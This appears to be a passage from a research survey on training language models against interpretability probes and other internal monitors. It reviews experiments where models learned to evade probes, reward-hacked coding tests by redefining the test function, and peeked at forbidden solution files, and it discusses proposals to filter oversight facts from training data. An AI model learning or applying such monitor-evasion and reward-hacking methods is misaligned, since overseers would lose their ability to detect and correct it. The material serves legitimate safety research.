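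The change in behaviour also carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, although the models had not trained on chess. The starting model peeked in 30% of episodes and solved 26% of puzzles honestly. After ordinary GRPO on Countdown, the model peeked in 99% of episodes. Models trained with a penalty peeked in at most 0.4%. They solved 48–60% of puzzles honestly when the penalty used their own activations, and 71% when it used the frozen reader.

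### Attached and detached scores against harmful answers

The harmfulness experiments are a harder test because the internal score was the only reward. Fel and colleagues used LoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct without its refusal behaviour. They compared two methods, both with a KL penalty. Libon and colleagues' method backpropagates through a probe and updates the probe after every step. The other method used a detached reward from a frozen copy of the starting model, with harm measured along the difference of means between harmful and safe answers. Each token's penalty combined the harm scores at that token and later ones, with less weight on later tokens.

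An outside grader scored the harmfulness of the models' answers to JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fel and colleagues also counted how many safe requests from the XSTest prompt set the models still answered. They picked the least harmful checkpoint that kept 95% of the starting model's general ability and answered at least 80% of those safe requests.

| Model and method | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe's AUC |
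|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, attached and updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen reader | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, attached and updated probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, frozen reader | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

The frozen reader did better on both harmfulness and monitoring, but it made the models refuse more often. On safe requests not used to choose the checkpoint, the Mistral model trained with the frozen reader answered 67%, compared with 91% for the one trained with the attached method.

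This comparison can't isolate the effect of gradient access, since the two methods also used different directions and different readers, and one kept updating its probe. Fel and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they used the same probe either as a loss or as a detached reward. After 50 updates, the original probe's AUC was 0.58–0.64 with the loss, whether or not they kept updating the training probe. With the reward, it was 0.84–0.86, close to the 0.87 of a run without a harm penalty. In the second, they added an attached penalty on the model's own activations to a method that used the frozen copy. On Mistral, the AUC was 0.82 without the added penalty and 0.67 with it. On Llama, it was 0.84 without and 0.74 with. Each setting had only one seed, but both controls suggest that the activation term caused the drop.

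Freezing the reader added little to this. When they computed the detached reward from the current model's activations and updated the direction after every step, harmfulness was about as low and the old probe's AUC was 0.84–0.85. The low harmfulness seems to come more from the choice of direction. When an attacker forced the answer to begin with compliant words, models trained with the difference of means scored 0.04 (Mistral) and 0.02 (Llama). Models trained with the other probes scored 0.31–0.44, even though those probes also ran on the frozen copy.

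A refitted linear probe had an AUC of 0.84–0.86 in the attached runs. This reconciles Fel and colleagues' results with Libon and colleagues' conclusion that their method preserves monitorability. Libon and colleagues refitted their probes after training, so they tested whether auditors can build a new monitor. Their results don't show that a monitor built before training still works.

Damage to old probes also spread beyond the penalised layer. The attached loss acted at layer 19, but its gradient passed through all the layers below, and old probes got worse from about layer 6 upwards. Moving an old monitor to another layer would therefore not have avoided the problem. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original layer-19 probe had an AUC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

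The loss also fell in another way in the attached runs. Fel and colleagues excluded tokens with unusually large activations from training, setting the cutoff at twice the starting model's median activation size. Over long runs, the activations grew until many tokens crossed the cutoff and the penalty no longer applied to them. A low measured loss could then mean that the model's activations had moved outside the range being measured.

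A monitor can keep working after the concept's direction changes. On Mistral, the difference of means rotated by up to 62 degrees in attached runs. It also rotated by about 50 degrees with the frozen reader, but there the old probe still had an AUC of 0.84. A probe can still separate harmful answers from safe ones if the average difference between them has a large enough component along the probe's weights.

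### Whether detaching the score makes it safe

In early 2026, Nanda wrote that he didn't know how much harder it is for training to break a probe when gradients don't pass through it. Fel and colleagues' results suggest that it is considerably harder, at least over 50 to 150 updates. Wong, Engels and Nanda found that training can still break a probe without those gradients, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026).

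Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on coding problems that the model could cheat on by redefining the function that runs the tests. A nonlinear probe at layer 22 read the model's current activations, and a flagged response lost as much reward as a correct answer earned. No gradient passed through the probe. The model still learned to cheat in most of the ten runs. At first, the cheating responses evaded the probe even when it was run on the starting model's activations, so the text alone was enough to evade it. Later, after cheating had become common, the trained model's activations began to score lower than the starting model's on the same text, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

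This doesn't look like ordinary drift. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, some models still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed, but the probe's scores on fixed texts didn't fall. The change under the penalty was also concentrated at layer 22, with some at layer 18 and none at layer 9.

The text term can affect activations indirectly, which may explain this result. Making a response more likely changes weights that also compute the model's activations. If low-scoring responses tend to occur with a particular internal state, training that favours those responses may strengthen that state, including when the model writes other text. This effect is weaker and less precise than that of a gradient through the probe, but it can build up over hundreds of updates.

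The experiments also differed in how often honest attempts succeeded. Suppose open cheating, cheating in unusual wording and an honest solution all earn a task reward of 1, and the probe scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. With a penalty weight of 1, their net rewards are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. An honest attempt that fails earns −0.1, so honest attempts beat the disguised cheating on average only if they succeed more than 90% of the time. In Countdown, the honest method became that reliable. Wong and colleagues' model could solve only about 20% of its coding problems at the start, so cheating that the probe missed offered a much larger advantage. Nanda argues more generally that gradient descent usually takes the easiest path, so a penalty doesn't need to be as robust when a good alternative is available.

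Wong and colleagues tracked the average change in score, while Fel and colleagues used AUC in their harmfulness runs. AUC would not change if a detached penalty lowered every score equally.

The results so far suggest that attached training has broader effects than detached training. Fel and colleagues' attached loss damaged old probes in most layers, while the changes that Wong and colleagues found after detached training were mostly local. This is weak evidence, because the two studies used different models, probes and measures. One commenter on Nanda's essay guessed that detached training would be worse, because a model that learns to evade by trial and error might evade many probes at once, while backpropagation would break only the probe it passes through.

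Freezing the reader rules out evasion through activations, but the text term still rewards any wording that gets a low score. In the example above, disguised cheating is worth 0.8 whether the probe runs on the current model or on a frozen copy. Fel and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they extended their harmfulness runs to 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. The original probe still had an AUC of about 0.85 and harmfulness was still 0.01, but answers to harmful requests had grown to the 256-token limit, filled with moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases. The models answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests, respectively. This shows that longer training can keep exploiting a score even when the monitor still works, although it isn't obfuscation because the harmful behaviour was gone.

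### Keeping what the monitor reads separate from what reward changes

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, offers a more principled way to protect a monitor in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees with critics that straightforwardly training language models against interpretability tools is "almost definitely a very bad idea", but he thinks the human brain does something similar without immediately ruining its own signal.

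His example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. The brain's reward system must therefore be responding to something in the person's learned model of the world, much as a probe reads a concept from activations.

Byrnes argues that this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and updates beliefs when predictions turn out to be wrong but desires in response to reward. He models desires roughly as a learned linear score over beliefs. If the belief that a friend is suffering feels bad, reward can change what the person wants to do about it, but it doesn't directly edit the belief, so in his words "the loop doesn't close". In gradient terms, the reward has no activation term acting on the part the monitor reads.

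Byrnes later added a qualification that matches the text term. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans available, one that triggers an alarm and one that doesn't. Learning from prediction errors wouldn't create or favour the second plan, but if the system happens to try it, reward will make it more likely. Something partway towards that plan might also earn a little more reward, and the system could improve on it step by step. Byrnes still considers this much safer than the ordinary case, because reward can only select among plans the belief system can already form. He also thinks people often find ways around their own social instincts, so he doesn't present the brain as proof that the approach is reliable.

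Language models don't have this separation, a difference Byrnes himself calls a "huge disanalogy". The same weights that predict what will happen also determine what the model writes, and an RL update can change any of them. Detaching the score doesn't fix this, since the text term still updates the weights that produce the activations.

A frozen copy does separate the two, because reward never updates it. But it interprets the text in its own way, which may differ from the trained model's. If the model learns something during RL that the copy doesn't know, such as which test cases are faulty, the copy may not recognise when the model exploits it. Another option would be to freeze every layer up to the probe and train only the later ones. The probe would then give the same score to the same text, as the background probe did when Fel and colleagues froze their image model and trained only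 the classifier on top. However, the model couldn't learn anything new in the frozen layers.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested gradient routing, a method that controls which weights each training signal can change. Developers could let a reward based on internals update only the weights responsible for desires. It isn't clear that a language model has such weights, or that developers could create them without making the model less capable. The same commenter asked whether the separation would have to begin in pretraining, and whether training would still find a less direct way to evade the monitor.

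## Penalties applied during pretraining

No published study seems to have tested a probe penalty in large-scale language-model pretraining. In the nearest experiment, Wehner and Fritz added a toxicity penalty to the next-token loss, but they did so while fine-tuning a finished model. The arguments about applying penalties earlier in training therefore rest on theory, small networks, and pretraining methods that work differently.

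One argument for applying the penalty early is that nothing in the network depends on the concept yet. In a finished model, many circuits may use the concept, so when a penalty blocks one encoding, building another can reduce the training loss. If the penalty acts from the start, circuits can form within its constraints. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, add that networks lose plasticity early in training and that the connections formed by then are difficult to reshape. However, an evasive encoding that forms early might be just as hard to remove.

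Pretraining changes every weight, and Olmo 3's peak learning rate was about 300 times higher in pretraining than in DPO, so a concept's representation can move in many ways. The next-token loss also rewards keeping almost any information that helps to predict text. To predict what a con man in a novel says next, a model has to represent that he is lying, so a deception penalty would oppose the next-token loss on every such passage. At the start of training, the model also has no concept of deception to probe.

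*DETER* (2026), which suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining, describes a similar conflict. Ordinary training on medical text teaches the model medicine while suppression counteracts this, and a larger model might have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives and keep the knowledge. Filtering medical text out of the ordinary pretraining data reduces the conflict. At the largest scale tested, filtered models needed 0.10 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model's medical loss, and models with suppression needed 2.09 million. Early suppression therefore meant that relearning took about 20 times as many tokens, but 2.09 million is still only 0.010% of the pretraining tokens.

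### Why a penalised concept grows back

Fel and colleagues analyse the competition between a task and a constraint in a network with two linear layers, the simplest one in which a concept can move. The input x contains some legitimate features and one unwanted feature u. The first layer computes z = Wx, and a linear head w turns z into a prediction. They assume that training has already taught the network to use u, and then delete the directions in which z encodes it. If P is the matrix that deletes them, the prediction becomes

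ŷ = wᵀPWx

This deletion is the limit of a very strong penalty on those directions. Training then continues with P fixed.

With the squared loss ½(ŷ − y)², the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction is the residual, δ = ŷ − y. Let W_u be the column of W that multiplies u. It adds W_u × u to z, which adds (Pw)ᵀW_u × u to the prediction. By the chain rule, the derivative of the average loss with respect to W_u is Pw × E[δu], and gradient descent moves the opposite way:

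rate of change of W_u = −Pw × E[δu]

Pw is the part of the head that remains after the deletion. E[δu] is the average product of the residual and the unwanted feature u, so it measures how strongly the model's errors correlate with u. The concept grows back at a rate proportional to this correlation.

In a converged model, the correlation E[δu] is zero, because any remaining correlation could be used to lower the loss. Suppose the best prediction gives u a coefficient of β, and u is independent of the other features with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Deletion removes the u term from the prediction, so E[δu] becomes −β and W_u starts to grow at the rate β × Pw. This rate doesn't depend on how much of u the layer still encodes, so regrowth starts immediately, even after a perfect deletion. If β is zero, meaning that the task has no use for u, this regrowth doesn't occur.

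For example, suppose β is 2, Pw has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. The first update to W_u restores 0.01 × 1² × 2 = 0.02 of the coefficient. If the head stays fixed, each step restores 1% of what is still missing, so half is back after 69 steps. Growth stops when the prediction uses u fully again and the residual no longer correlates with u.

Deeper networks make this easier. In a residual network, where each block adds its output to a running activation, training gives every block below the deletion the same push to rebuild u. The blocks above the deletion can write u back into the deleted directions, and in a language model, attention could also bring u in from another token.

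Fel and colleagues conclude that such interventions suit fine-tuning more than pretraining, because a short run can stop before the deleted concept, u, has fully returned. This works best when the legitimate features partly predict u. The model then quickly recovers some of its lost accuracy by relying more on those features, while also starting to rebuild u. Later, it slowly shifts the remaining weight back to u. At a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the right moment leaves 2% of the extra loss caused by the deletion and 53% of the original reliance on u. If u were independent of the legitimate features, recovering as much of the loss would restore about 86% of the reliance. In both cases, training to convergence restores all of the reliance.

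Extending this theory to pretraining is an inference, since Fel and colleagues start from a trained model, which they represent by giving each feature its own direction in the first layer. In a new network, the two factors in the equation would start out differently. The model's output would be close to zero at first, so its errors would correlate with every useful feature, and E[δu] would already be close to −β. But the head's weights would also be small, so u would grow slowly until training had increased them.

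A new network may also have no separate direction to penalise. Fel and colleagues point out that a two-layer linear network with one output, trained from small weights, learns only one direction. If the target is 3a + 2u, the layer can store just that sum, and deleting the direction that carries u also deletes the legitimate feature a.

In a language model, penalizing a direction chosen before training would probably achieve little, because the concept could form in any of thousands of other directions. The developer would have to keep refitting the probe. In Fel and colleagues' small residual network, repeated refitting eventually led to a nonlinear code. That code grew more slowly than a linear copy, but pretraining is long enough that slow growth offers little protection.

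### An adversary that trains alongside the model

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) was an early test of continuous refitting on small text classifiers. The goal was to classify tweets without using the author's race, gender or age. An LSTM, an older kind of language network, read each tweet and produced a final activation. One small network used this activation for the main task, such as predicting whether the tweet was positive or negative. A second, the adversary, used it to predict the protected attribute.

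Training optimized both objectives together. A layer between the LSTM and the adversary passed activations through unchanged but multiplied the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary therefore learned to detect the attribute, while the reversed gradient changed the LSTM to make detection harder. In the previous section's terms, this is an attached score from a probe that updates at every step.

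In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy at detecting race fell to about 50%, or chance, and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the LSTM and trained a fresh classifier with the same design on the same tweets. After 50 epochs of training, the adversary scored 49.0% and the fresh classifier scored 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the fresh classifier reached 59.7%.

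| Main task | Attribute | Recovered without an adversary | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the sentiment task, but very little of the information about gender. Its own accuracy was near 50% in every case, so its score didn't reveal the difference. This is likely because the LSTM changed whenever the adversary learned a pattern, so a low score could simply mean that the adversary had not yet adapted to the latest change. The fresh classifier had a fixed set of activations to learn from.

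Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, stronger penalties and several adversaries at once. Each helped, but none removed everything, and training became unstable when λ was above 5. Restarting the adversary at intervals didn't improve the results further.

These were small classifiers, and the researchers had balanced the data so that the attribute didn't predict the main label. The information probably survived because it was tied to words that the classifiers needed for their main task, especially for race, which was inferred partly from dialect. Language-model pretraining would directly reward a model for encoding this information, since an author's dialect helps to predict the next word, so an adversary would probably find it harder to remove.

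Later methods edit the activations directly instead of training an adversary, so they don't need an adversary that adapts as fast as the model changes. They still depend on choosing the right detector, since nonlinear probes could still detect the background in Fel and colleagues' image model after linear erasure with LEACE.

### Giving a concept a place

Under a penalty, the loss falls when the model stops representing a concept in the direction that a probe reads. A developer can instead use a loss that falls when the model represents the concept in a direction chosen in advance, so that the auditor knows where to find it.

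Fraser and Wielopolski tried this in small autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They used colours as inputs and assigned red to the first of four or five dimensions. The extra loss on a labelled red example was 1 − z·v, where z is the activation, v is the assigned direction, and both have length 1. If v is (1, 0), an activation of (0.6, 0.8) has an extra loss of 0.4, and training reduces this by moving the activation towards (1, 0). A repelling version uses max(0, z·v), which is 0.6 here and zero for any activation at least 90 degrees from v. This version is essentially a probe penalty. It doesn't determine where the concept goes, so an auditor has to search for it afterwards.

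About 83 red labels among 96,064 training examples were enough to produce the intended layout in all 60 runs of each design. In the most selective model, removing the red direction while the network ran raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left the other colours intact. But permanently deleting the weights for that dimension also damaged cyan, which had used the same dimension.

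In a second design, Fraser and Wielopolski pulled red examples toward the dimension and pushed all examples away from it, to keep other colours out. Deleting the dimension raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan intact. A random colour would give an error of about 0.33, so the model seems to have had no usable copy of red elsewhere.

Five dimensions leave little room for a second copy of the concept, but a language model has thousands, and nothing in the attracting loss prevents it from also encoding the concept elsewhere. A probe on the assigned direction might then detect the concept perfectly while the model's behaviour depends on the other copy. Concept bottleneck models come closer to ruling this out, because they first predict a set of concepts and then compute the answer from those predictions. Fraser and Wielopolski note that these models need labels for all the concepts, which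 would be a heavy requirement in language-model pretraining.

Gradient routing, which a commenter suggested to Byrnes, assigns a concept to weights instead of activations. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by masking the gradients from selected training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a variant called selective gradient masking to collect a model's knowledge of biology in one set of weights during pretraining and then erase it. On Wikipedia text, this gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering out biology articles did, whether or not the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

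Gradient masking does not reward a low monitor score, so it creates no direct pressure to evade a monitor. But erasing the weights does not help an auditor detect deception, because a probe can detect deception only if the model keeps a concept of it.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining method that leaves toxic text in the model's context but doesn't reward the model for predicting the toxic words. The model is still trained to predict the harmless words that follow. If an insult precedes "that was a cruel thing to say", the model has to understand the insult to predict the reply. The trained models became better at recognising toxic content without producing more of it. For an auditor, this is a more promising aim than penalising every internal trace of toxicity, because the next-token loss favours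 keeping the concept of toxicity.

### Keeping facts about oversight out of the data

Developers can also filter pretraining data, which changes what the model learns without adding a penalty. Anthropic has used a classifier to remove harmful information and then pretrained models from scratch on the remaining text. This reduced the models' harmful knowledge without otherwise degrading their capabilities.

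In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes filtering out facts about specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms. Cam points to recent models that reason about their own training. GLM-5.3 spontaneously considered how its actions could affect its future behaviour through training, and Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how GRPO reinforces different behaviours. Cam is confident that filtering would be somewhat useful, but says the reasons rely heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments.

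Filtering can help only if a model would otherwise use information about a monitor to evade it. The linear model contains no information about probes. Its concept grows back because gradient descent strengthens it, so removing every paper about probes from the training data would make no difference. *Out of Context Obfuscation* found that models taught about a fictitious monitor evaded a lie-detection probe only when they had learned a concrete strategy and had a strong incentive to use it. This suggests that removing specific evasion strategies matters more than removing every mention of oversight.

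Filtering may hold up better than suppression as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical content token by token and found that the effect increased with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered one trained with about 7,000 times less compute. However, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a study of protein models by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that filtering was effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A model could also learn filtered facts about oversight later through a web search.

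Removing text about AI could have side effects as well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that such text influences how aligned a model is, and that this influence weakens during post-training but persists. Filtering out facts about oversight might therefore change behaviour the developer didn't mean to change.

*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) was an early argument for this kind of filtering. It warned that developers would need to remove more than the documents with canary strings, which authors add to mark a text for exclusion from training. It also said that it was fair to object that a model without this knowledge would be much less useful for alignment research, but that this objection applies only to plans that depend on AI systems doing such research.

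## Penalties applied during supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Researchers have tested internal-state penalties more directly in fine-tuning than in pretraining, although mostly on small or mid-sized open models. A developer can add a probe's score to the loss, use a probe to select preference pairs, or change the activations during training. These approaches put quite different pressure on the monitor.

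### Adding a probe's score to the loss

Wehner and Fritz wanted a model to learn from toxic text without becoming more toxic, which would be useful to a developer training on unfiltered social media posts. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever gave toxic responses. They trained it for one epoch on 10,000 online comments labelled toxic in the Civil Comments dataset. For each batch, they added the frozen probe's toxicity probability to the loss. In another run, they rotated among ten probes.

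They then counted toxic responses to 100 new comments and computed the AUC for the probes used in training, two held-out probes, and two probes refitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
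| Ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The starting model gave toxic responses 22% of the time, so the penalty prevented little of the increase. It may have prevented none, since the difference between 38% and 35% is three responses and each condition had one seed. In a separate comparison of settings, ordinary SFT gave 40% and the ten-probe penalty gave 37%, so repeating a run changed the result almost as much as the penalty did. Increasing λ didn't reliably reduce toxicity. With λ between 1 and 1,000, toxicity ranged from 32% to 37% when the probes took turns, and from 36% to 42% when their scores were averaged.

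The penalty's small effect is unsurprising, because neither the penalty nor the next-token loss directly rewarded less toxic responses. The training text was fixed, so the penalty could only change the model's activations, while the next-token loss trained the model to write toxic comments.

The monitors still worked fairly well after training. Compared with ordinary SFT, adding one probe to the loss lowered that probe's AUC by 0.032 and the held-out probes' AUC by 0.010. The held-out probes' AUC may have fallen less because probes trained on different samples had quite different weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25. If two weight vectors with that similarity have length 1, moving an activation 4 units directly against one lowers its probe's score by 4 and the other's by only 1.

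Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered the scores of toxic and harmless examples together. That would leave the AUC mostly intact but could cause a detector with a fixed threshold to miss more toxic examples.

Frozen probes failed more clearly in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where the model trained on its own responses. Training against them left harmfulness above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while training against probes updated after each step reduced it much further.

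The same method also improved honesty. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against deception probes that they kept updating, then tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has already stated. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe at each layer, and to 0.75 with several. The model's answers stayed coherent, and it often challenged the false premise in a request. Linear probes refitted after training still detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98–0.99, about the same as before.

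In the harmfulness runs, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses, and many responses were disrupted text, especially from Mistral. A probe loss penalises unwanted activations but gives the model no example of a good answer.

### A fixed penalty that training eventually gets around

A penalty on fixed features can work well at first and then fail. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give incorrect financial advice and tried to stop the misbehaviour from spreading. This is a demanding test because the model has to learn one bad behaviour without the others.

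They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They compared the original model with a misaligned version and found 20 features at layer 20 that controlled the misbehaviour. Steering the original model along these features made it misbehave, and steering the misaligned model in the opposite direction repaired it.

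During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model ran on the same text. The penalty applied to a feature only if training had moved it beyond the copy's value in the misaligned direction. For example, if a feature that rises with misalignment has a value of 1.0 in the copy and 1.5 in the trained model, the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25. If its value in the trained model is 0.6, there is no penalty.

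After one epoch, the model misbehaved on 40% of unrelated prompts without the penalty and on 21% with a moderate one. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but made 12% of responses incoherent. Penalizing the 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Across six domains, one setting reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%.

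When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. To test whether changes in later layers were responsible, they froze every layer above the penalised one. The misalignment still returned, so those changes weren't necessary. They then replaced the model's layer-20 activations with the original model's while it wrote its answers, and the misalignment disappeared. This showed that the misalignment still depended on layer 20, apparently through directions the penalty didn't cover. They searched that layer again and found other features that could steer the misbehaviour. Penalising these as well kept misalignment lower.

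This fits the theory from Fel and colleagues in which a blocked concept grows back in another direction, and a short run can end before it has fully returned. An auditor who watched only the original 20 features would probably have missed the problem, because the penalty held those features near their starting values.

### Letting a probe choose the preference pairs

In their DPO experiments, Wehner and Fritz used the probe only to prepare the data. They generated candidate responses to 10,000 prompts and trained on 70% of the resulting pairs. As a baseline, they instead chose the pairs with a RoBERTa toxicity classifier, which takes only the text as input. In a third version, they averaged the toxicity probabilities from ten probes.

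| Who chose the pairs | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three versions reduced toxicity from 23%. Surprisingly, the probes performed worst after training with the text classifier, which does not use the model's internal states.

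Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to preserve the features the probe reads, because the model has to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones according to the probe's scores. They argue that when a text classifier is used instead, the model has no access to the representations behind the judgments.

However, the model has no access to the probe's representations either. The probe scored the responses before training, using the starting model's activations, and its scores were used only to label the preference pairs. No gradient passes through the probe, and training doesn't reward the model for keeping the probe accurate.

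A weaker version of the explanation could still be right. The probe's labels depend on a direction that already exists at layer 20, so DPO might fit them by strengthening the connection between that direction and the model's output. A text classifier's labels may depend on other features, and learning those could change the layer more. This hypothesis would explain why training on probe-chosen pairs does little to degrade the probe.

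The same RoBERTa classifier chose the baseline's pairs, graded its toxicity and labelled the examples used to judge the probes. If the model learned toxic wording that this classifier misses, its true toxicity would be higher than 11%. A probe that correctly flagged such wording would also seem to be wrong, provided that the AUC came from the trained model's own responses, as the original probe data did.

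Another reason for caution is that the refitted probes scored lower than the held-out ones in the baseline (0.770 versus 0.866). A probe fitted to the new activations should usually do at least as well as an old one. Too few toxic examples, or noise from a single seed, could explain the lower score.

Fel and colleagues found no such damage when a text-based judge chose the pairs. They sampled four responses to each harmful request, had the judge pick the least and most harmful, and trained on these pairs with DPO for 50 updates. On Mistral, harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.25, while the original probe's AUC fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. On Llama, the AUC stayed at 0.87. These runs also had one seed each, but the AUC was measured on fixed texts, so a change in the models' writing could not affect it. So training on text-based labels doesn't always damage probes, and the large gap in Wehner and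 Fritz's table may be specific to their setup.

High AUCs after DPO also don't show how the model changed internally. Wehner and Fritz note that they can't tell whether the model stopped reasoning in a toxic way or kept its toxic representations while writing harmless text. Toxicity is also easy to grade from the output, unlike deception, which Cundy and Gleave targeted by labeling DPO pairs with a lie detector.

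In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used an early probe penalty to select responses without training the language model. They put a sycophancy probe inside a reward model, a separate network that grades responses. For each prompt, they generated up to 32 responses and kept the one with the highest reward after subtracting λ times the probe's score.

They set λ so that the probe's score, weighted by λ, varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward. For example, if the standard deviations are 2 for the reward and 3 for the probe's score, λ is 0.75 × 2 / 3 = 0.5. They then asked for feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and measured how much the user's opinion affected the feedback. Choosing from more responses made the feedback more sycophantic under the original reward but less sycophantic under the adjusted one.

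Selecting among 32 responses could favour sycophancy worded in ways the probe misses. But Papadatos and Freedman never changed the language model's weights, so their results can't show whether training against the probe would have led to evasion.

### Sycophancy that the training examples don't show

Filtering or relabelling data works best when the unwanted behaviour is visible in the data, and in Olmo 3's preference training it mostly isn't. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traced the 7-billion-parameter model's sycophancy through its training stages. The researchers asked the model factual questions, had the user object to its answers, and measured how often it changed them. This rate more than doubled during DPO and then stayed stable during RL.

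Most of the increase came from pairs in which a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a much weaker one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. The strong model is also far more sycophantic, and DPO seems to pass on this difference even through pairs that don't show it. When Fel and colleagues had a language model inspect the pairs, it labelled fewer than 1% as sycophantic, and in those the sycophantic response was more often the rejected one.

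They therefore left the pairs unchanged and penalised the model's reliance on sycophancy. They applied the gradient-times-input penalty from the Waterbirds experiments to the DPO margin, along a sycophancy direction. The margin measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. DPO could still increase the margin using other differences between the responses.

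In the run they used to study monitoring, they computed the direction from 4,706 conversations in which the starting model had first given the right answer, subtracting its average activation when it stood firm from its average when it gave in. They recomputed the direction every 10 steps of the 975-step run. The penalty acted after block 17 of 32.

The penalty kept sycophancy near its pre-DPO level, and the model kept nearly all of DPO's improvements on six benchmarks. It also worked on a 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 and a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with λ between 0.1 and 1.

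Several alternatives, including filtering the data, subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward, and prompting for sycophancy during training, did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less overall. Fel and colleagues suspect such methods need some visible sycophancy in the data to act on. But two other reliance penalties, which replace the sycophancy coordinate or add noise to it, also failed, so penalising internals is not enough on its own.

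Monitoring was tested only on the 7B model, with one seed. The original sycophancy direction's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe remained perfect throughout. Sycophancy therefore stayed readable in this model, whereas the same kind of penalty partly erased background information from DINOv2 on Waterbirds.

The monitoring test was fairly easy, however, because it used pairs of template replies, such as "I stand corrected" and "I stand by my answer", and the probe read the words before the final answer letter. A perfect score shows that the model still represents the difference between an apology and a firm reply, but subtler sycophancy could be much harder to detect. There was also no plain DPO run for comparison, so some or all of the old direction's decline could be drift that DPO causes without the penalty.

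To locate the change, Fel and colleagues also copied blocks from a penalised model into the ordinary DPO model. Copying five adjacent blocks that ended around the penalised layer transferred about 75% of the reduction in sycophancy, with almost no effect on benchmark scores. Copying single blocks from above that layer transferred none of it. The penalty therefore seems to have changed the activations at that layer more than how later layers use them. A probe at that layer reads those activations, which may be why the old direction became less accurate.

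### Deleting a concept while the model trains

In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, the loss contains no monitor score. The developer finds the direction v of an unwanted concept, with length 1, and deletes it from the activation h in every forward pass:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The later layers make their prediction from h′, the gradient passes back through the same deletion, and the optimiser updates the weights. After training, the developer runs the model without deleting the direction.

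For example, suppose the activation is (3, 1), the concept's direction is (1, 0), and the next layer has weights (0.5, 2). Deletion changes the activation to (0, 1), so the output is 2. If the target is 3, the error is −1, and with a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, the second weight rises to 2.1. The first weight stays at 0.5 because its input was zero, so the concept has the same influence on this layer's output as before once the deletion stops.

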